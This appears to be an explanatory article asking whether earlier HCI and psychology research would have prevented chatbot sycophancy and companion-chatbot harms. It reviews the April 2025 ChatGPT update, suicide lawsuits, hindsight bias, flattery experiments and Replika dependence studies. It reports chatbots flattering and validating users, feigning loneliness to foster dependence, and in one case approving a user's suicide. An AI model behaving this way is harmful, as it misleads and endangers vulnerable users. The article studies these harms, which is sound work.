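# Whether earlier engagement with human-computer interaction research and psychology would have prevented sycophancy and companion-chatbot harms

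## What went wrong, and what is said to have been preventable?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its users more than accuracy or their own interests warrant. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Families had already gone to court over a second problem, alleging that their children had formed deep attachments to chatbots and come to harm, in some cases by suicide. Some of these suits concern companion chatbots, which are designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

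Psychologists had studied flattery and attachment long before sycophancy and companion-chatbot harms arose, and so had researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and respond to computers. Some critics conclude that AI developers could have avoided both problems by engaging with this work earlier.

Part of the dispute concerns a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to give high-scoring kinds of answers more often.

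If people tend to rate agreement highly, a chatbot trained on their ratings will tend to agree with them. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the April update, that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

### The events

The lawsuits mainly concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and Character.AI, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes as a platform of chatbot "characters" that mimic human conversation and relationships.

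- February 2024: Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI in Florida, died by suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.
- October 2024: his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the suit that JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) describes, alleging that the company's chatbot contributed to his death.
- 11 April 2025: Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, died by suicide, on the date given in IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*.
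- 25 April 2025: OpenAI completed the release of the sycophantic update, which it began to withdraw three days later.
- August 2025: Raine's parents sued OpenAI, which denies their allegations, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.
- November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI followed, on behalf of people aged 17 to 48, in the count of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group.
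- January 2026: Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others, on terms that the court papers reported by Jamaica Gleaner (2026) do not disclose.
- June 2026: Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).
- 14 October 2026: eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it used sycophancy to build dependency, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain.

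Texas sued nine days later. Oregon followed on 17 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

The deaths are established, as is the fault in the April update, which OpenAI admits. The claim that chatbots contributed to any of the deaths remains an allegation. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the eight states had not proved their claims in court when they filed them.

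The two harms differ in almost every respect that matters for prevention. The update reached users in general, whatever their state of mind, and lasted about four days. The attachments grew over weeks or months in a small share of users, many of them minors. Six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits were adults, so an age limit would address only part of the problem. Raine died two weeks before the update, and Setzer, who used another company's product, died more than a year before it, so a test that caught the update in late April would have come too late for both.

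Sycophancy and companion-chatbot harms overlap. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI returned users to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Some people probably encountered a milder form of the same flattery every day for months.

It is hard to say how many people came to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for the *New York Times*, found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. These estimates do not measure harm caused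 by ChatGPT, because some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot and OpenAI's analysis does not distinguish them from the people whom ChatGPT made worse.

### Three explanations

Critics of the companies often call the harms foreseeable. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, an emeritus professor at Duke University, and his co-author Ramos wrote in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that no mental health professionals took part in training ChatGPT, and that the danger to some users "should have been apparent to their creators (and probably was)". ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that comes from treatment.) The Center for Humane Technology described the cases in the November suits as "foreseeable outcomes of design choices". Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was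 not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Frances and Ramos argue as clinicians that constant validation is the wrong response to someone who needs help testing beliefs against reality. Krueger draws on her own tests of OpenAI's technology, years before the lawsuits, when she asked about suicide and eating disorders and got some disturbing answers. Neither argument relies on older experiments about flattery or humanlike machines. The danger may have been foreseeable to a psychiatrist, or to anyone who spent an afternoon testing the model, and HCI research may have added little.

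A second group of statements is about how new the behaviour was. A scholar who holds this view might argue that much of the older research examined how people respond to programs scripted by a designer. By this reasoning, the findings may not apply to chatbots trained on human approval, which learn their own ways of pleasing people, adapt them to each user, and can keep doing so for months.

OpenAI has come close to saying that the harms could not have been foreseen, though it has not argued the case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, recalled that puzzling emails from users in March 2025 had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before". In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote "We can't predict every issue", and added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In its defence in the Raine case, as quoted by Hindustan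 Times, the company blamed the death partly on "unforeseeable use".

These statements from OpenAI deserve limited weight because the company has a great deal of money at stake and may have found the behaviour new only because it had never looked for it. The court filing is a legal argument about Adam Raine's conduct and has no bearing on whether older research applied. The technical differences between old and new programs make a better case than OpenAI's statements.

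Other critics think the companies knew enough and chose growth. The Center for Humane Technology argues that OpenAI knew of the risks and put the race for AI dominance first. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the eight states blame a reckless pursuit of profit. Kentucky similarly alleges that Character.AI designed its products in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", according to the complaint quoted in The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*. Both companies reject these accusations. Character.AI has said it puts its users' safety first. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

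Frances and Ramos belong in this camp too. They call the priority given to engagement "a brilliant business decision to maximize profit, but a reckless clinical decision". That is in tension with their complaint about missing experts. A psychiatrist on the staff could have explained the danger to makers who did not understand it, but would have told them nothing new if they "probably" understood it already. The two views are compatible if the psychiatrist would also have had the power to stop a release, though prevention would then have depended more on that power than on the expertise.

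### What a "would have prevented" claim requires

No one can test directly whether involving more psychologists before or during 2024 would have prevented a harm, but there is evidence about each condition the claim depends on. Earlier research could have prevented a harm only if it existed, applied to the new systems, reached the people making the decisions, and changed what they decided.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
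|---|---|---|
| The research existed | Publications from before the harm that describe the effect | Only vague warnings, or findings that came afterwards |
| It applied to the new systems | The same effect when experimenters use modern chatbots | An effect that disappears or reverses |
| It reached the people who decided | Memos, consultations, tests or expert staff inside the company | Decision-makers who never encountered it |
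| It changed their decision | Similar cases in which such advice stopped or altered a product | Cases in which a company had the advice and went ahead |

All four have to hold, so doubts multiply. In symbols, with E, A, R and C for the conditions in the order of the table, the probability that research would have prevented the harm is at most

P(E) × P(A given E) × P(R given E and A) × P(C given E, A and R).

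If each of the four steps is 70% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain is about 24% likely. The 70% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why old papers, however relevant, cannot settle whether earlier engagement would have prevented the harms.

A company can have the relevant knowledge and still not meet the third condition, because that knowledge may not reach the people who approve a release. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may displace other people. By OpenAI's own account, that work had not become part of its process for approving new models.

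A harm is foreseeable if someone could have predicted it, and foreseen if someone did. Sycophancy was foreseen, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a researcher who identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, though the people who approved the April update may not have had that warning in mind. Predictions also vary in how useful they are. It is safe to predict that some lonely people will come to depend on chatbots, but this gives an engineer little to act on. An engineer could test the more specific prediction that adding thumbs-up ratings to the training signal will make the model flatter people more.

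Preventing a harm is different from reducing or shortening it. A test before release might have prevented the April update, and closer monitoring might have ended it in one day instead of four. The harm from long attachments could probably only have been reduced. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the April update, with GPT-5, which was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said that it still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

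The answer also depends on who was supposed to engage with the research. A developer has control over the third condition: its product team can consult a psychologist next week, though it may not act on the advice. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, could have used methods from psychology to build a test for sycophancy, but a developer would still have had to adopt it. Funders of safety research had even less direct influence. A grant for HCI work in 2018 might have produced more studies, and more relevant ones for the systems that were coming, but companies would still have made their own decisions. A person could reasonably believe that developers should have consulted psychologists and doubt that funders would have changed much by paying for more psychology.

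For OpenAI, "earlier" engagement means engagement before the autumn of 2024, when it worked with HCI specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on its first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being.

### The trouble with hindsight

Anyone who reads the old research today knows what happened later, and this knowledge distorts their judgement. Once people know that something happened, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

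The classic demonstration is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of the paper, describes how he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and it came with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each After group received a different outcome, so three of the four received a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the passage and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

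Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which gave him 24 reported outcomes. In all 24 cases, the students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher average probability than the Before group. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one version, the Before group gave a British victory 33.8%, while the students who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

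Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts seemed relevant to them. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11, close to the Before group's 4.28. A decades-old paper on flattery by computers is in a similar position. It looks central after April 2025, but an executive who came across it in 2022 might have found it only moderately relevant.

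Asking people to ignore the outcome did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the mean rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess how others who had not known the outcome had answered. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This third task is uncomfortably close to judging what OpenAI's managers should have seen.

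Later research is more mixed. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderate effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures, which may come from a single sample. People can also correct themselves better than Fischhoff's second experiment suggests. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged an outcome with hindsight instructions and gave it an average probability of 58.9%, then lowered this to 49.2% when asked for a foresight judgement.

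Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to give less weight to claims of foreseeability, but a poor reason to dismiss them, because a shift of about ten points cannot make an obscure danger look certain. Fischhoff also accepted that some of the shift might be legitimate, since an outcome can teach people something about which facts mattered.

People's memories of their own predictions are less reliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A more recent experiment, *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, found the same memory error, even though participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable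 once they knew them.

The best protection against hindsight is a dated, written prediction made before the event. Frances and Ramos, and the Center for Humane Technology, wrote in 2025, after the harms, so their articles are weak evidence that the danger was visible earlier, though they may be right about the danger itself. Krueger's "it was foreseen" is also a recollection, but it is supported by memos and internal messages in which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI staff had debated AI companionship and emotional manipulation years before. Kwon's memory of a behaviour that the company "hadn't seen before" also needs to be checked against records from the time.

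Even warnings with known dates can mislead if one counts only those that came true, because people who predict many harms will be right about some, so failed expectations should be counted too. For example, OpenAI and MIT ran a study after ChatGPT launched a new voice so humanlike that testers told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. The researchers were surprised to find that the voice made no difference to users' well-being. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst.

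## What did earlier research say about flattery by computers and by people?

In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University asked whether people respond to flattery from a computer as they do to flattery from a person. The experiment appeared long before people complained about chatbots, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had already been running experiments on people's social behaviour towards computers for several years.

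In Miura and Nittono's *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before guessing. If the guess was wrong, the player typed in a new question to help the computer guess better in future. Some players then saw a compliment on their question.

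The three groups differed in what they saw and what they knew about it:

- The "sincere praise" group saw compliments and believed that these reflected the quality of their questions.
- The "flattery" group also saw compliments, but knew that they had no connection with what they had typed. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a popular book about this research, add that the experimenters told these players that the computer had no way of evaluating their work at all.
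- The "generic feedback" group saw no praise.

Afterwards the players filled in a questionnaire about their mood, their own performance, the interaction and the computer. The flattery group gave more positive answers than the generic group on all four, and responded much like the group that believed its praise was sincere. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

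The experiment had only 41 participants, about 14 in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation. When such a small study does find an effect, either the effect is large or the study has probably overestimated it. The result is still reasonable evidence that empty praise from a computer works better than no praise in one short game with nothing at stake. It is poor evidence that empty praise works as well as sincere praise, because even if those two groups had given identical average answers, the true difference could have been as large as three quarters of a standard deviation in either direction.

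### Why would anyone care what a computer thinks of them?

The experiment was part of a larger programme based on the hypothesis of computers as social actors, which holds that people apply the same social rules to computers as to people. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, reported 35 studies supporting the general idea. The studies recreated familiar social situations with a computer, a television or a picture in place of a person.

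People tend to be polite when someone asks what they think of him or her. In a 2010 radio interview, Marketplace's *Minding your p's and q's with your laptop*, Nass described an experiment that found the same behavior toward computers. Participants worked with a computer, then answered questions about its performance either on that computer or on another one across the room. They gave kinder answers on the computer they had worked with.

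Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, proposed that people respond to computers socially without thinking about it. A computer uses language and responds to its user, and these cues trigger habits so well learned that people don't stop to ask whether they fit. Nass and Moon rejected the explanations that people believe computers are human or that they are deliberately playing along. CSLI Publications' summary of its 1996 book *The Media Equation* gives an evolutionary reason, that the human brain has not changed fast enough to keep up with modern media.

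The evidence for why people respond socially to computers was weaker than the evidence that they do. Fogg acknowledges in his textbook, *Persuasive Technology*, that no studies had shown exactly how computers trigger these responses. People in the 1997 flattery group knew they were dealing with a computer. If the mindlessness account is right, the response doesn't depend on a mistaken belief about the machine, so reminding chatbot users that they are talking to a machine would do little to protect them from its flattery.

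A second experiment looked at what people do for a computer, beyond what they say about it. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for each participant, giving half of them very useful information and the other half mediocre information. In the second task, which the experimenters presented as unrelated, participants could help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they wished. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on another, identical computer.

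Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to another one. Those who stayed also worked longer (104 seconds against 60), made fewer mistakes and reported a better mood. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed made more mistakes and reported a worse mood than those who moved.

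Some of the published statistics look wrong. With 19 people in each group, the test value for the number of comparisons would imply a gap of almost five standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The degrees of freedom for a supplementary set of tests across all four groups do not fit a design with 76 people either. The direction of the effect may well be right, but I would not rely on its size. People also did the computer favours in return for useful information, so the experiment is relevant to flattery only if people treat a compliment as a favour too.

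Other researchers doubted that people treat computers the way they treat other people. Shechtman and Horowitz challenged the claim in *Media Inequality in Conversation* with an experiment in which participants held a structured text conversation. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human, and concluded that a computer did not merit the same social status.

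The most relevant qualification comes from a 2006 study by Punya Mishra, who repeated with computers an earlier experiment on feedback between people. Mishra's *AI's Honey Trap* explains that when another person judges them, people infer what that person expected of them. Praise for succeeding at an easy task can come across as an insult because it suggests low expectations, while criticism for failing at a hard task can be encouraging because it suggests the speaker expected more. When a computer gave the feedback, participants took it at face value and preferred praise, even for trivial achievements.

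This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, since people applied only part of the social rule. But it makes flattery by computers look more worrying. Between people, suspicion about the speaker's motives somewhat limits the effect of praise. Mishra's participants seem to have dropped that suspicion when the speaker was a machine.

### Flattery between people

Psychologists had a much longer record of research on flattery between people. The modern work goes back to 1964, when the social psychologist Edward Jones wrote about ingratiation, which means winning people's goodwill through praise, agreement or favours. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) reviews the research that followed. Most researchers treat flattery and "opinion conformity", which means telling people that their opinions are right, as the core of ingratiation. Opinion conformity is also an indirect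 form of flattery, because agreeing with a person's opinion implicitly praises their judgement. Together, the two behaviours cover most of what people now call sycophancy in chatbots.

Ingratiation is thought to work in two ways. Jones observed that people find it hard to dislike anyone who seems to think highly of them. People also feel they should return a favour, and a compliment counts as one. This second effect connects ingratiation to the reciprocity experiment.

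The evidence that ingratiation makes people likeable is far broader than the evidence on flattery by computers. Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis covered 69 studies. According to Park and colleagues, its results matched earlier findings by Jones and others that flattering people and agreeing with them tends to make the flatterer liked, whereas self-promotion does not. Field studies also linked ingratiation at work to better performance reviews, higher pay and promotion.

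Park and colleagues cite experiments in which people readily recognised flattery of others but were less cynical about flattery of themselves. This seems to be because people examine a pleasant message about themselves less critically and search their memories for things that confirm it. Someone who hears "you have great judgement", for example, remembers the occasions when that was true. Repeating the compliment makes it even more convincing.

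Recognising flattery does not fully protect people from it. Park and colleagues cite research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) as evidence that compliments can influence people somewhat even when they suspect or know the praise is insincere. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* goes further and calls even obviously manipulative compliments "remarkably effective". In the 1997 study, a group of 14 people warmed to praise they knew was empty. That result would be a curiosity by itself, but even the more cautious claim makes it more believable, because it suggests that people also respond to insincere compliments from each other.

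### Executives who stuck with a failing plan

Almost all of this research was about what the flatterer gains. In 2011, nearly fifty years after Jones, Park and colleagues remarked that there was little theory or research on harm to the person being flattered. They tried to fill that gap, and their study is the closest precedent for the worry that a sycophantic chatbot damages its users' judgement.

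In January 2001 researchers sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above $100 million. Of these, 572 replied, and 451 remained after the researchers excluded those who left within three years and those for whom they had too little information from directors. They also surveyed managers and directors who dealt with these executives, and 3,135 answered. One question was how often in the past year they had complimented the executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue, and the average answer was 3.64 times. They had also expressed agreement they did not fully feel an average of 3.31 times. The executives' own reports of how often they received compliments matched these answers well.

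To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked the executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of their peers, and asked the managers and directors to rate the same executives. Executives counted as overconfident if they rated themselves higher than the managers and directors rated them. The researchers then tracked how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using its debt, product range and spending on things such as advertising, research and equipment. They compared this with how well the company had been doing relative to its industry.

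Executives who received more flattery and agreement were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24) and changed their strategies less (−0.29). Both correlations are modest, and flattery accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. Overconfident executives were especially unlikely to change their strategies when their companies were performing badly, and companies that kept their strategies in that situation tended to go on doing badly. At poorly performing companies, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery ultimately raised the executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

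This was an observational study, so something other than flattery could explain the results. Park and colleagues tested several other explanations. The people around flattered executives did not privately consider them worse at their jobs. Accounting for narcissism made no difference, and neither did accounting for the executives' overconfidence a year earlier, in the 313 cases with the necessary data.

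Flattered executives had heard negative information about performance, competitors and the industry about as often as other executives had. Flatterers apparently hadn't kept problems from them; the executives had received the warnings and given them too little weight. If chatbots affect people in the same way, adding accurate facts to a flattering answer may not undo the harm.

The flattery in the study came mostly from directors and senior managers, whose opinions on strategy an executive has reason to respect. Favourable press coverage was similarly associated with sticking to a strategy, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery by colleagues. They suggest that executives may not regard journalists as experts. In 2011, nobody knew whether people would respect a chatbot's praise as much as a colleague's or only as much as a newspaper's. The study also covered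 only American executives, who have unusual power and unusually many flatterers.

### The advice a developer would have received

A company that consulted this literature might have learned the wrong lesson. Nass and Yen drew this rule from the 1997 experiment: "don't hesitate to praise, even if you're not sure the praise is accurate". They offered it mainly as advice for dealing with other people, but Nass also applied it to software. In the interview with Marketplace, he complained that spelling checkers only point out mistakes, and suggested a message saying that the user's spelling was improving, "whether in fact it's improving or not". He said users would like the program more, believe it had caught more errors, and pay more for it. When the presenter worried that this made people easy to manipulate, Nass replied that making them happier served a public good.

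Nass was talking about small kindnesses in an office, and nothing suggests that he would have recommended validating the beliefs of a person in a mental health crisis. But people who say that developers should have listened to HCI researchers usually assume that those researchers would have advised against flattery, and Nass, one of the best known on the subject, described it as a product feature.

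Some researchers were warier. In their reciprocity paper, Fogg and Nass themselves called for research and debate on when such persuasion was ethical. *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery in Games* (2015) warned that praising players for their intelligence could make them anxious about it, so that they avoided chances to improve. A developer would have received different advice from different researchers, and a clinician might have been more useful than any of them.

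### What a careful reader could have predicted in 2020

The safest prediction was that people would like a machine that flattered them, even if they knew its praise was worthless. Research on flattery by people strongly supported this, and research on flattery by computers mostly agreed, although Miura and Nittono's two experiments, with 72 and 60 participants, found no increase in liking.

The evidence on trust was less clear. In the 1997 experiment, flattered players thought their computer was as smart as the accurate one. But Nass and Yen also describe an experiment in which people thought a computer that criticised was more intelligent than one that praised. A reader of this research could have expected users to keep trusting a flattering chatbot, though perhaps not more than a blunt one.

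The findings on liking and reciprocity made it reasonable to infer that people would return to a flattering machine, but these computer experiments were short laboratory sessions and could not show what happens after weeks of daily use. They also provided little evidence about young people. When Chiasson (2004) set out to test how children respond to praise from a computer, it was still unknown whether the findings for adults applied to them.

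Earlier research on flattery went beyond fixed compliments to computers that adapted to their users, as modern chatbots can. Nass and Yen report that people preferred a computer whose personality changed to match theirs over one that had matched from the start. They explain this as unspoken praise, because a computer that becomes more like its user implies that the user was right all along. A reader could therefore have expected adaptation to make flattery more powerful.

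No one could have learned from the studies that a machine would start flattering people without instructions to do so, because the researchers decided when the computer would offer praise. Fogg, in *Persuasive Computers*, defined a persuasive computer as a technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviour, and wrote that computers "inherit" their intentions. On that view, a company worried about flattery should look for the person who decided to put it in, but a chatbot trained on human ratings may flatter people without anyone having decided that it should.

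By 2020 researchers had begun to train language models on human ratings. Someone who knew this, and also knew that the flattered players in 1997 had rated their interaction more highly, could have predicted that the training would reward flattery. That prediction required knowledge of machine learning as well as psychology.

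## What was known about emotional attachment to chatbots?

Other researchers had studied attachment to chatbots directly, and by February 2024, when Sewell Setzer died, a developer could have read almost sixty years of their work.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and replied with a question or a prompt. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that he had written the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he warned, based on a handful of anecdotes, that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

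In an experiment published in 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard randomly assigned 101 adults to three versions of a month-long exercise programme. Two groups talked every day to Laura, an animated adviser on their home computers, and the third had no adviser. In one group, Laura made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations, while in the other she discussed only exercise. On the last day, 69% of the people with the friendly Laura chose to tell her they would miss her, compared with 35% of those with the businesslike one. Three people from the friendly group pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. Laura's friendliness did not measurably increase how much people exercised.

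Laura spoke scripted lines and people chose their replies from menus, so the technology of 2005 was enough for a designer to create a bond deliberately. Bickmore and Picard warned that once people trusted such a program, marketers could use it to manipulate them.

### People who befriended Replika

Most of what researchers knew about attachment to chatbots before 2024 came from users of Replika, a companion chatbot that Luka launched in 2017. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had more than 10 million users by 2022. People in the industry also knew about Replika, and OpenAI staff debated it among themselves.

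Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had already formed a friendship with the chatbot Replika (*My Chatbot Companion*, 2021). The 11 men and 7 women had an average age of 36 and had answered posts on sites such as Facebook pages for Replika users, according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian institute where Skjuve worked. Most had started out of curiosity. They told the chatbot more as they came to trust it, and they confided sooner than people usually do with each other because they did not fear its judgement. Some talked to it less often once the relationship had settled, but they still valued it.

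The people interviewed about their friendships with Replika reported mostly good effects. They felt better, and some found it easier to talk to other people afterwards. A few may have withdrawn further from the outside world, though they did not regard this as a loss. Because everyone in the study had already become friends with Replika, the interviews could show how attachment develops but not how often it does.

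One interviewee could not imagine ever deleting the chatbot, and Skjuve worried about the power this gave Luka. In 2019, when Replika was free, she predicted that once the company began to charge, some users would feel that it had lured them into a relationship and now wanted money for it. In late 2020 Luka moved several free features into a paid subscription, and Laestadius and colleagues found posts from people who could not afford it, some of whom mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

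Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, tried to explain why such bonds form. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to describe the tie between a child and a parent. A frightened child stays close to the parent and goes to them for comfort, then feels secure enough to explore again. Xie and Pentina looked for the same pattern in interviews with 14 Replika users. Many had downloaded the app when they were lonely during the pandemic, and others after a break-up or an illness. Some kept it open while they worked or talked to it every night before sleep.

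Nine of the 14 felt some attachment, and four of those described deep attachment or even addiction. One man said the time he spent with his chatbot had harmed his real life. Another lost interest in his chatbot and became rude to it once social distancing rules were relaxed and he could see people again. That fits the theory, which treats distress as the trigger for attachment.

Xie and Pentina's small sample of 14 probably included only 12 outside participants. The researchers messaged 42 people on a Replika forum on Reddit, and 12 agreed to talk. The other two participants, a student and a professor, appear to be Xie and Pentina themselves, who had also recorded their own experiences with the app.

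They nevertheless came closer than other researchers to predicting the later lawsuits. They wrote that offering an app like Replika to teenagers "could have a long-term impact on their future interpersonal relationships", because teenagers might rely on the chatbot for support they would otherwise seek from friends. But in the same conclusion, they advised developers to make chatbots' responses "human-like, reliable, and error-free" so that users would feel supported. A product team could have read that as advice on strengthening attachment, much as it could have read Nass's advice on praise as a reason to add flattery.

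Xie and Pentina also report that Replika users could vote each reply up or down, and that the app ranked possible replies by their share of upvotes. Attachment research before 2024 therefore included at least one chatbot that its makers had tuned to human approval, though by a cruder method than RLHF.

### Dependence

The most detailed account of harm came from Laestadius and colleagues. They searched the same Reddit forum for posts containing words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack". After they discarded irrelevant results, 582 posts from 500 usernames remained, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They read the posts and sorted them by theme. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both.

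The researchers concluded that some users had developed emotional dependence, which psychologists define as clinging to a partner even though the relationship is distressing. They thought this differed from a compulsive phone habit because these users believed that Replika needed them. The chatbot told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty for neglecting it and pictured it sitting by the phone. Another wanted to stop but felt unable to delete a "depressed" Replika that had become a best friend.

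Dependence made other failures worse. Replika sometimes gave dangerous answers to users in crisis, and in one case agreed that it would be a good thing if the user killed themselves. Some users found such replies funny, but others who had no one else to turn to felt worse. Software updates also caused distress, because a companion's personality could change overnight.

These posts cannot show how common dependence was. The forum's 36,800 members in late 2021 were a tiny share of Replika's users, and the search terms picked out people discussing mental health. Each post describes one point in time, so it rarely shows whether the chatbot or the distress came first, though lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika.

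Laestadius and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot has no needs, so its emotional demands are "not inherent" and a company could remove them. They were less sure that a company could make a chatbot less humanlike without making it less comforting.

Laestadius later told Scientific American that round-the-clock validation carries "an incredible risk of dependency". The 2022 paper focused more on the chatbot's apparent neediness, so her later remark may partly reflect what has happened since. Before 2024, the connection between flattery and attachment was less obvious than it looks now.

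In *My AI Friend*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2022) interviewed 19 people about what friendship with Replika meant to them, and found that it resembled human friendship but centred more on the user's own needs. In *Friend, mentor, lover*, Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023) combined qualitative and quantitative methods and proposed that engagement with a chatbot can lead to dependence on it.

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis published more reassuring evidence in 2021. They had 118 people talk to another chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times over three weeks. Every measure of the relationship declined, and the researchers concluded that people could not make friends with it. Because the participants had not chosen the chatbot themselves, the study avoided the main weakness of the Replika interviews. A developer might reasonably have taken it as evidence that attachment was confined to a small,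 unusually lonely group.

But Mitsuku was a poor companion. According to Laestadius and colleagues, users found it predictable, it built no shared history with them, and it did not encourage them to confide. Replika did better on all three counts. The reassuring evidence from Mitsuku therefore applied least to the chatbots that companies were trying to build.

### Evidence that companions help

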